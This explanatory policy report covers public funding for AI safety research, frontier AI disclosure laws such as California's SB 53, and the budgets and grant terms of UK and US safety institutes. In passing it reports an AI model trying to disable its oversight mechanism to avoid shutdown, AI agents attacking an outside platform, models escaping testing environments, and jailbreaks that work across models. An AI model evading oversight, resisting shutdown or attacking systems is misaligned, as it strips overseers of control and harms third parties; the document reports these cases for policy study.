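# Public funding for AI safety research and disclosure duties for frontier AI companies

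## Why governments pay for safety research and require disclosure

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The few companies that build the most capable systems hold most of the information researchers need. Governments have responded by funding independent research, whose questions, methods and publication the developers do not control, and by requiring developers to disclose how they train, test and deploy their models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted disclosure laws, the European Union's AI Act imposes comparable duties, and members of the US Congress are drafting their own bills.

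### What the developer knows and outsiders do not

The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable foundation models at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose models that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can then be used in many different applications. Because capability is hard to define in a statute, lawmakers usually use the computing power spent on training as a stand-in. They measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and California's law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

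A company first collects training data by crawling the internet, licensing material from vendors and paying people to produce it. The model is a very large set of numbers called weights. A computing cluster runs the data through the model and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts the data well. In later rounds, the company trains the model on demonstrations, ratings and tasks with checkable answers so that it follows instructions and solves problems. Engineers don't specify the resulting abilities in advance, so the company has to test the model to find out what it can do. At this stage, only the developer knows which data it used, how it obtained them and how well it protects the weights from theft.

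Before a model is released, its developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or how it tends to behave. Outside testers sometimes take part. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gave OpenAI's o1 model reason to expect that it would be shut down if it pursued its goal. The model tried to deactivate the oversight mechanism in 5 per cent of cases, a figure OpenAI published in its safety report on the model. Such results depend on the tester's technique, because giving the model better tools or more attempts may reveal abilities that a quick test misses. Only the developer knows which tests it ran, which results it left out and how thoroughly it tested the model.

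A company's staff often use a new model before the public has heard of it. If the company later sells access over the internet, it keeps the weights on its own servers, along with records of user requests, detected misuse and failures. Some developers publish the weights instead. Outsiders can then inspect the model, though the training data may stay secret, and the developer can no longer monitor much of the model's use.

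Bommasani and colleagues measure these gaps with the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. The average score was 32 per cent for the sources of training data, 47 per cent for risks, 31 per cent for measures against those risks and 15 per cent for effects after release. The scores predate California's law. They are based on reports the developers submitted, so they measure how much companies disclosed but not whether it was true.

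Most of what companies publish about safety appears in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a standing policy that names the severe risks the company tests for, the thresholds at which it acts, and how it acts. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) also lists governance structures and alignment with recognised risk-management standards in its description of the legal duty. A transparency report, which companies often call a system card or model card, accompanies a particular model and covers its uses, limits and risk assessments.

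Anthropic's 2025 publications show how the documents work together. The company's rule called for stronger safeguards, labelled ASL-3, once a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In February, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude 3.7 that there was a "substantial probability" the next model would need them. In May, it added the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Outsiders could follow the reasoning but had to take the test results largely on trust.

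### The case for public money and the case for disclosure

Knowledge of how AI systems fail is close to what economists call a public good. Once somebody has published a method for detecting a dangerous ability, every developer can use it without leaving less for the others. The company that paid for the work collects only part of the benefit, so it has reason to fund less of it than society would want. For example, Bommasani and colleagues point to research in which jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) written for one language model worked on many others, so a remedy is worth far more to the industry than to the firm that finds it. Much of the harm from a failure would also fall on people who are neither the company's customers nor its shareholders, and every week of extra testing delays the release of a firm racing its rivals.

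Companies still have reasons to do some safety research. They want models that follow instructions, and they fear lawsuits and bad press, so they will pay for work that improves the product or protects the brand. The shortage should be worst where the work has little commercial value or might embarrass whoever funds it, such as repeating a company's own tests or comparing rival models on the same hazard. The public-good argument therefore supports directing public money to such work, but it doesn't establish how much to spend. Grants are also not the only remedy. Bommasani and colleagues mention insurance as a way to make companies bear more of the cost of the harm they cause.

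The argument for disclosure would hold even if companies spent heavily on safety. A regulator, a customer or a government department buying software cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one if both offer the same assurances, so the careful company earns little for its care. If both have to publish their practices and somebody checks them, a lapse becomes visible and expensive. Bommasani and colleagues expect a "race to the top" to follow, but that depends on customers, investors or officials acting on what they read.

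Bommasani and colleagues draw their main historical support from the oil industry. A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures, and ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled the path of global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company's public statements stressed uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. The comparison understates the AI problem in one respect. Academic scientists reached much the same projections as ExxonMobil because anyone with instruments can study the atmosphere. When an AI model runs only on its developer's servers, outside researchers can study it only as far as the developer permits.

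The public-good argument supports funding research and the argument for disclosure supports a statute, but in practice each policy works poorly without the other. Researchers with a grant but no disclosed facts can probe the released product, but they cannot tell how it came to behave as it does or whether the company saw the same fault before release. Disclosures, in turn, need expert readers, because only specialists can test the claims in a safety report. Even an outside evaluation needs to come with disclosure of how long the evaluator had the model, whether the developer paid, and what the evaluator was free to publish.

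California's law imposes disclosure duties on companies and sets up a consortium to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant "to support AI research and safety testing", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis (2025). The federal government has so far favoured funding research over requiring disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for investment in three branches of safety research: interpretability, control and robustness. It also notes that the administration opposes state laws that it considers burdensome. By mid-2026, few details had emerged of how the administration would carry out its research plans.

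### From voluntary commitments to SB 53

Disclosure by frontier AI companies was voluntary at first. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from developers, and the G7 governments agreed a code of conduct. Both encouraged companies to publish transparency reports. OpenAI itself was then advocating licences for powerful models. In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising public transparency and more detail for trusted parties such as their home governments. Companies that broke these commitments risked little more than damage to their reputations.

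California's SB 1047 would have gone much further, placing duties on developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors, and requiring the ability to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. In the part of his veto message quoted by CSIS, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous.

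Newsom then asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, for advice. The resulting California Report of June 2025 took no position on any bill and proposed an approach called "trust but verify". Developers are trusted to describe their own risks and safeguards because they understand their technology best. Verification comes from outside evaluators, legally protected whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after release.

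In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the California State Assembly's summary, it requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. It also adds incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Its verification requirements are weaker than those the report had suggested. In July 2025 legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before passage, so developers only have to say whether they used one. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, and Illinois's law includes the outside evaluation requirement that California removed.

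The US federal government, meanwhile, has returned to relying on promises from AI companies. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### The evidence dilemma, and the objections from both sides

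In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the attack. Wiblin discusses the case in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. California Governor Newsom's office refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

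*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in deciding how fast to respond to AI. Because AI changes so quickly, governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, while governments that wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. The phrase comes from the international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because the law makes companies produce evidence now that later rules can draw on. It calls the law a first step that should not be the last. This endorsement is not independent, since Scott Singer was a lead writer of both *Trust but Verify* and the California Report, and Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report, helped write *Trust but Verify* before moving to Anthropic.

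Some free-market advocates also support starting with disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

Others think even this is too burdensome. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities and be expensive to comply with. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, object that many state AI bills impose costs on the rest of the country that far outweigh any local benefit. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a stake in the outcome, before Newsom signed SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues reply that industry norms are so immature that companies could reveal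 much more at little or no cost, for example by publishing what their competitors already know and giving more sensitive material only to government. The low scores of 2024 make that plausible for general descriptions of risks and safeguards, but not for a specific unpatched vulnerability. Publishing one can do real damage, and Bommasani and colleagues themselves want those able to fix it to be told first.

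Large developers already follow many of the practices that the new laws require. This weakens the complaint that the laws are costly, but strengthens the complaint that they may change very little. CSIS describes the most widely accepted measures as a "minimum common denominator". A company can also honestly disclose a weak safeguard, and some scholars warn of "transparency washing", in which publication takes the place of improvement.

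Newsom's own government has moved towards this view. Its November 2026 recommendations would have the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, and would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let officials order an emergency shutdown. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, officials could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. CSIS analysts, whose study ran until June, had concluded that shutdown provisions were losing support. None of the proposals had become law by early December.

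Much of the disagreement is about how much time there is. Wiblin, who supports the November plan, thinks that AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of developing their successors as early as the summer of 2027, and that any limits on this must be in place within nine months. If he is right, a law that spends its first years gathering evidence will gather it too late. Experts disagree widely about the pace of progress, and a rule written hastily around one forecast could be useless or harmful. But a law that gathers evidence first also depends on legislators still having the chance to act on what it finds.

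## Deciding how much to spend and who should pay

The public-good argument does not determine how large the budget should be. Current budgets are a poor guide, because governments use the labels "AI safety" and "AI security" for several kinds of spending. Some of the money pays officials to test models, some funds grants to outside researchers, and a good deal goes to defences against hackers and pathogens. A legislator who counts all of it will overestimate how much independent research it funds.

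### What governments spend now

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, often before release. It is the best-funded government agency that regularly does so, as Reid (2026) writes in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*. The spending plans of the UK's science department, DSIT (2025), give AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, enough to "maintain current operations". Because wages and prices rise, the flat £60 million will buy less each year.

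The government changed course in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI. According to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the increase followed security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models that had put pressure on governments to act. The Treasury did not say how many years the money must last. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise AISI's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year.

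The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The budget news service Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress directed at least $55 million to AI research and measurement at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. AISI's £60 million is eight times CAISI's budget, at about $1.34 to the pound. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six to one and says AISI has more than three times the staff.

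Members of Congress have proposed two different increases in funding for CAISI. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a bipartisan discussion draft from June, would authorise $100 million a year for three years. A separate bill that Obernolte sponsored, which the House science committee approved unanimously, provides $20 million a year. FedScoop reports that Obernolte offered an amendment to raise that to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Even the larger figure would be only a ceiling, since Congress has to appropriate the money separately. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills carved out of the discussion draft had reached the House floor by mid-September.

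The $300 million would also have to cover the 27 duties that Obernolte and Trahan list for CAISI, including work on watermarks, fraud detection, semiconductor supply chains and a list of occupations that need training. The same money would pay for licensing the outside auditors of frontier developers and handling incident reports. Testing frontier models might receive only a modest part of it.

Canada's 2024 federal budget committed C$50 million over five years to a national AI safety institute, about 2 per cent of a C$2.4 billion AI package that went mostly to computing power. The European Commission relies partly on contractors. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help to its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. In New York State, a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help officials review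 companies' safety frameworks. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital funding. Capital funding normally pays for buildings and equipment, so that total is a poor guide to how many researchers the centre can employ.

Grants to outsiders are smaller. AISI's Challenge Fund has £5 million and offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, enough for 25 grants of the maximum size. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by AISI for research on keeping AI systems under human control, has £27 million. In the United States, none of the 27 duties in the House draft is to award research grants. Another part of the draft offers prizes for work on interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs, according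 to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. But the same competition also covers chip design and border security.

The UK's October package applies the label "AI security" to much more than safety research. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, counts more than £415 million under that label, of which AISI's £120 million is 29 per cent. Another £165 million goes to biosecurity, including a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £130 million goes to finding software vulnerabilities and defending against cyberattacks. All of this may be worth funding, and better defences would limit the harm from a misused model, but detecting an outbreak faster doesn't help a regulator judge whether a new model will resist its developer's control. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) mentions another item in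 the Budget that is harder to classify, £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. If the unit publishes what it learns, it will contribute to safety research as well as to policing.

### Ways to set a budget

In the best-known proposal, published in *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety, and they wanted safety spending to be comparable to spending on making AI more capable. A fixed share is easy to explain, and the safety budget grows automatically with the field.

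The UK figures show roughly what the rule would mean for a public funder. The UK government says that UKRI, its main research funding body, has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI for 2026 to 2030. DSIT planned £240 million for AISI over the same four years, or 13 per cent of the two budgets combined. If AISI also spends the extra £120 million by 2030, its total will be £360 million, or 18 per cent. Reaching one third would take £800 million, more than twice that total.

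That calculation is rough. It understates the safety share because some of UKRI's AI money will support safety research, and overstates it because UKRI also funds AI through its general programmes. The same ambiguity about what counts would make a legal quota easy to meet on paper, since a funder could count cyber defence as safety and a company could count the work that makes its chatbot more polite. The one-third figure also reflects a view about priorities rather than an estimate of what the necessary research would cost, so it is more useful for checking a budget than for drawing one up.

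A government can instead decide what work it wants done and estimate the cost. Suppose it wants an institute to test 12 new models a year for four hazards each, and each test takes five specialists two months. Those 48 tests would require 480 person-months of work, or 40 full-time staff. At an assumed $300,000 each for pay and overheads, the staff would cost $12 million a year, more than CAISI's entire budget. The institute would also need computing power, secure facilities and people to design new tests. The workload and pay figures are invented, but an estimate like this is more useful to argue about than a percentage, because anyone who disputes it has to say which tests to drop or how to do them more cheaply.

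Pricing a testing institute this way has its own risks. The agency usually supplies the estimates, and it has an interest in listing many tasks. An institute can also have the staff it needs and still achieve little. Transformer reports that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Money is a plausible part of the explanation, but the White House also removed CAISI's newly chosen head after four days, and in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, neither of which a larger appropriation would have prevented.

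The best guide to how much to spend on grants is the total value of the good proposals that a fund turns away for lack of money. To measure this, reviewers decide which applications deserve funding without knowing the budget. If they approve 80 projects at an average of £150,000 and the fund can afford 50, the shortfall is £4.5 million. The number of applications is much less informative, since a well-advertised fund attracts weak ones. The shortfall can understate how much good work could be funded, because researchers who think their chances are poor don't apply. A new fund has no past applications to go on, so it has to begin with a guess and adjust after its first round.

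These methods suit different parts of a budget. It makes sense to base a testing institute's funding on the cost of defined tasks, and grant funding on the proposals that went unfunded. Comparing the total with overall spending on AI research shows whether it is badly out of proportion.

### Safety grants beside the industry's capital spending

Campaigners for bigger budgets often compare public funding for AI safety with what the industry invests. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times after first-quarter earnings and reported by Tom's Hardware. The Alignment Project's £27 million, or about $36 million, is roughly $1 for every $20,000 of that spending.

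The comparison gives a fair sense of scale, but it can't show how much safety research is enough. Capital spending pays for land, buildings, power equipment and chips. Much of that capacity will serve paying customers, some of whom use it for cloud computing unrelated to frontier models. Safety research mostly pays for people, and the cost of working out how to detect deception in a model doesn't rise when a company builds another data centre. One third of $725 billion would be about $240 billion a year, far more than the field could use, and Bengio and colleagues were talking about research budgets, not capital spending.

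The two sums also cover different periods, since the Alignment Project's grants support research over more than one year, while the $725 billion is for one year. The Alignment Project is a single fund, and the comparison leaves out AISI's own budget and the companies' own spending on safety. Adding £60 million for AISI raises the share to about 0.016 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so the $725 billion includes little spending by two of the most important developers. A comparison with company spending on AI research would be better. Companies don't publish that spending with safety listed separately, but a disclosure law could require them to.

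### Taxpayers, developers or donors

Funding safety research through general taxation means that researchers don't depend on developers for their income. It also suits research that produces knowledge everyone can use. But safety then has to compete with everything else in the budget, usually every year. CAISI's funding stayed at $10 million for three years while the models it tests changed greatly. Taxpayers also pay to study risks that a few profitable companies create.

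Charging the developers would address that complaint. A user fee recovers the cost of regulating or serving the company that pays it, whereas a levy can raise money for wider purposes, such as grants to universities. Obernolte and Trahan propose a user fee that CAISI could charge large frontier developers and the licensed auditors, but only to recover its own costs. The money would go into a separate account that CAISI could draw on without a new vote in Congress. The cap protects companies from an agency that wants to grow at their expense, but it also prevents the fee from funding a large grant programme outside CAISI's duties.

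The closest precedent is a 1992 law that let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies that apply for approval of new drugs. The agency hired more reviewers and its decisions became much faster, and fees now pay for most of its work on human drugs. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, after the agency has negotiated performance goals with the industry. Critics think this gives companies too much influence over their regulator and puts too much weight on speed. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times, though the agency disputed their analysis.

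The precedent applies only in part. Drug companies accept fees because they can't sell a drug without approval and lose money while they wait. CAISI doesn't grant approvals, so developers would gain less from paying fees and have less reason to press for speed. If a later law required official clearance before release, AI reviewers would face the same pressure as drug reviewers. Congress also lets the drug agency collect fees only if Congress maintains its own contribution. The House draft lacks this safeguard, so legislators could let company money replace tax money, making the agency dependent on the firms it supervises.

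If five developers split $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million. That is about 4 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the draft's $500 million threshold, but a tiny share for Google's parent company. A charge proportional to revenue would be fairer, though a conglomerate would then pay on sales unrelated to AI. A charge based on training compute would track risk more closely, but companies would have to report their compute reliably. The draft leaves these choices to CAISI's rulemaking.

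A levy of 0.1 per cent on the four companies' planned capital spending would raise $725 million a year, over seven times what the House draft authorises for CAISI. The industry could therefore afford a serious programme. But capital spending would be a bad tax base, because the levy would miss developers that rent their data centres and fall on cloud facilities that never train a frontier model.

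Voluntary contributions are the quickest to arrange. HM Treasury says that OpenAI and Anthropic will support the new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the laboratory's public funding. That figure overstates what the companies give up if they value the credits at list price, since running a model usually costs its owner less than it charges. Credits also tie the recipient to the donor's products. That may be acceptable for a laboratory that uses AI to look for pathogens, but a donor whose models are being judged by an institute has some influence over the institute's work if it can withdraw its support, even if it never does. Companies and charities also contribute to the Alignment Project, whose pooled fund makes researchers less directly dependent on individual donors.

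A testing institute should therefore get most of its money from taxes or compulsory fees, with the rate set in law and the tax contribution protected. Company gifts are safer as extra money for grants, and only if the donors have no say in who receives the grants. No source of money guarantees independence from the government, as the ban on CAISI's publications shows.

### Would more public money help?

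Some economists worry that public research money displaces private spending. A developer might employ fewer testers if it knows AISI will look for weaknesses in its next model. DSIT uses an official estimate that each pound of public research spending instead draws in about £2 of private research spending, but that is an average across all fields and comes from a department defending its budget. The wider evidence is mixed. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed the econometric studies in 2000 and found that about a third of them reported public money replacing private money.

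Nobody appears to have produced a comparable estimate for AI safety, so the DSIT figure isn't enough to settle the matter. The risk surely depends on what the government buys. A developer saves money if the government tests its model for free before release, but not if the government charges a fee or only repeats the company's own tests and publishes the results. Disclosure would also help, since a company that had to report its safety staff and computing power could not cut them unnoticed.

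Another objection is that safety research speeds up the race it is meant to make safer, by making AI more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on human ratings. Safety researchers helped develop it, including Paul Christiano, who now leads AI safety at CAISI. OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Christiano has argued that safety work needed the technique and that companies would soon have found it anyway. Both claims are plausible, but neither can be tested now.

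Better evidence comes from safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many of these benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so research that improves the scores may simply be making the model better at everything. A public funder can ask applicants whether commercial development would produce the same result within a year or two. The answer will often be no for work on detecting hidden behaviour or checking a developer's claims, and yes for work on making a model follow instructions more reliably. Some funded research will still improve general ability, but that is more a reason to choose projects carefully than to spend less.

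The most practical objection is that too few people are qualified. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs for testing could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reports. If the supply of researchers is fixed, a bigger budget mainly raises their pay. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that much of the increase in American federal research spending had gone to higher pay for scientists and engineers. Higher pay at a public institute may still be worthwhile if it attracts someone from a developer, but a grant that only moves a researcher between safety groups adds nothing.

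The supply of specialists can grow over time. The Alignment Project received many more applications than it could fund, which suggests that researchers in neighbouring fields such as mathematics and computer security will move into AI safety when there is funding. Doctoral places and fellowships add people more slowly. Unlike specialists, computing power can be bought as soon as there is money. The shortage of specialists therefore limits how quickly a budget should grow more than how large it should eventually be.

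The House draft by Obernolte and Trahan would let CAISI pay technical experts as much as the vice president earns, well above the normal federal scale, and keep unspent money for later years. Both provisions would help an agency whose budget rose tenfold at once. But the section that establishes CAISI would expire three years after enactment, and few researchers will leave a secure, better-paid job for an agency that may close before they finish a long project.

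## Awarding grants and protecting their independence

Government officials with a grant budget have to choose which research to fund, who should do it and on what terms. AISI's Alignment Project is a useful case because the institute has published its selection criteria, its guidance to applicants and the contract for projects the UK government pays for.

### From the call to the award

A grant programme's scope limits what its research can find out. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets applicants two problems: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The institute wants new methods, and the criteria in AISI's *How to apply* favour proposals that "go beyond incremental improvements". These criteria disadvantage replication, so a government that wants researchers to repeat developers' own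 tests needs a separate call for proposals.

The call opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million and closed six weeks later. Researchers anywhere in the world could apply, whereas an earlier AISI scheme, described in AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024), accepted only applicants based in the UK. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limits the first application to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget.

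AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers judged each application on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Applicants had to pass on all five, and reviewers shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team worked for about four weeks with a "research sponsor" from AISI, who helped improve the plan and the budget. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. AISI kept the sponsors off the panel to avoid "advocacy bias", according to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (AISI, 2025).

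About 1 application in 13 succeeded. Reviewers turned down seven out of eight applicants based on the short form, then funded 60 of the 101 who remained. This spared some 700 teams the work of writing a full proposal. But reviewers rejected most ideas after reading little more than 1,000 words and a list of earlier publications, which probably favours established researchers. Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback. In February 2026, DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the winning projects, which came from 8 countries.

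AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports awards totalling over £27 million, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The mean grant is about £450,000, but this figure is rough because AISI elsewhere calls the £27 million the total available, and some of it may be computing credits. At that average, the £15 million available at launch would have paid for about 33 projects. Later contributions, including OpenAI's, paid for the rest.

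AISI first promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, according to the project's website, it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. The 41 shortlisted teams that missed out would be the obvious candidates for more money. If all 41 proposals deserved funding, the first round could usefully have spent about £18 million more, but AISI has not said how many its reviewers thought good enough.

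### Who can wait to be paid

AISI pays its grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. Under the grant agreement published by DSIT, a team must do and pay for a month's work before claiming for it. It submits the claim by the tenth working day of the next month, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving it. If a team spends a £450,000 grant evenly over a year, or £37,500 a month, it claims for January in mid-February and may receive the money in mid-March. By then it has had to find at least £75,000 elsewhere to cover its spending, and a late approval would increase that amount.

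A university can cover such a sum until it is reimbursed, but a new non-profit with four staff and no reserves probably can't. The non-profit may also fail AISI's check on applicants' finances. AISI will consider making one payment in advance only in exceptional circumstances.

The lead applicant must also have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole project, which excludes most doctoral students. Independent researchers may apply, and AISI will try to find an organisation to manage the grant for them. Instead of a grant, companies may receive investment in exchange for shares. AISI recommends four to six months for projects it funds directly, compared with six to 24 months across the programme. A team that has to recruit a researcher could spend much of that time hiring, although AISI told applicants they could include recruitment in their timetable.

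Paying in arrears protects taxpayers from funding work that never happens, and the UK Treasury's rules discourage departments from paying recipients before they need the money. But an organisation without reserves needs the money on the first day. A funder could advance such an organisation three months of costs and deduct the advance from its last claims. On an average one-year grant, the advance would put about £112,000 at risk.

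### What the contract lets the funder do

Grantees cannot normally negotiate DSIT's agreement, so its wording matters. The table compares the protection a grantee would want with the published terms.

| Subject | Term that would protect the grantee | Published terms of the Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Donors have no vote, and the fund names its reviewers | A separate panel reviews full proposals, but each funder may also score them by its own criteria |
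| Publication | The grantee may publish any result after a short security review with a deadline | The contract contains no such guarantee, and AISI settles restrictions case by case |
| Conflicts of interest | Donors, reviewers and grantees all declare their interests in public | Grantees must manage their own conflicts, and AISI considers conflicts during selection |
| Changes | The funder can change or stop the work only for reasons listed in the contract | DSIT may change the scope or the amount on reasonable notice, and either side may end the grant on 30 working days' notice |
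| Ownership | The grantee owns the results | The grantee owns them, and the government may use and publish them |

The most serious gap is that grantees have no guarantee they can publish. DSIT clearly expects them to, since they may charge publication costs to the grant. But AISI told applicants that restrictions would depend on the funder and project type, and that they should ask the funder about any requirements before releasing results. The contract also forbids grantees from disclosing DSIT's confidential information without consent, and it defines that information broadly enough to include information the parties develop during the project. Most findings should fall outside this restriction because grantees own what they produce, but findings from joint work with an AISI sponsor could be harder to classify.

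Another clause allows DSIT to stop payment and demand its money back if an employee of the grantee "brings the Authority into disrepute". Much of this wording resembles British departments' general grant terms, and there is no sign that DSIT aimed it at critics of AI policy. A cautious university lawyer might still advise a researcher to soften a report that would embarrass the department.

Some results need to stay private for a time, such as a jailbreak that developers have not yet fixed. A contract can allow for this by setting a fixed delay before publication. In guidelines issued in 1999, the US National Institutes of Health treated 30 to 60 days as a reasonable time to delay publication while a patent is filed, and a similar limit would suit most security reviews. Grantees need a date after which they may publish if the funder has not responded.

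DSIT's agreement covers only the projects DSIT pays for. Other members of the coalition may use their own contracts, so two teams in the same programme could have different rights to publish. RAi UK (2025), a university-run programme for research on responsible AI, avoids this problem by making its grants under the standard terms of EPSRC, a public research council, and requiring each recipient to apply the grant conditions to every partner. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder of high-risk research, also publishes its contracts. Its standard agreement (ARIA, 2024) includes a schedule of royalties, and it has a separate agreement for individuals, which could suit researchers who have no employer.

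### Whether donors influence the findings

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. It announced the grant as $7.5 million, with the charity Renaissance Philanthropy helping to administer it. BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as saying that its money would not "influence the existing process" for choosing projects and would only allow the fund to support more of them.

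The timing makes that plausible for the first round. OpenAI announced its gift on 19 February 2026, one day before DSIT announced the awards and four months after the deadline for full proposals. But Anthropic and Amazon Web Services belonged to the coalition from the start, and AISI's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria. AISI could resolve the question by publishing which funders used their own criteria and whether their scores changed any decision.

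Personal ties are also hard to avoid in such a small field. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter as advisory board members. Bengio founded LawZero, which received one of the project's grants, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. Because of ties like these, a fund should publish the names of its reviewers and record who stood aside from which decision. The ties do not show that anyone steered money, and the advisers may have had no part in selection.

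The best evidence on how funders affect findings comes from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues examined research comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report that a treatment worked and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. They scored no worse on the usual checks of scientific method, so the bias more likely came from choices those checks miss, such as which rival treatment to test against and which results to publish.

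In a 2008 study, Erick Turner and colleagues checked how journals had reported 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that nearly every trial had succeeded. These findings are the strongest argument for giving researchers a contractual right to publish.

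Researchers' opinions can favour their funders as much as their data can. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the articles whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 94 per cent concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 per cent of the rest. Some of that gap may exist because the industry sought out researchers who already agreed with it, but the literature would mislead readers either way.

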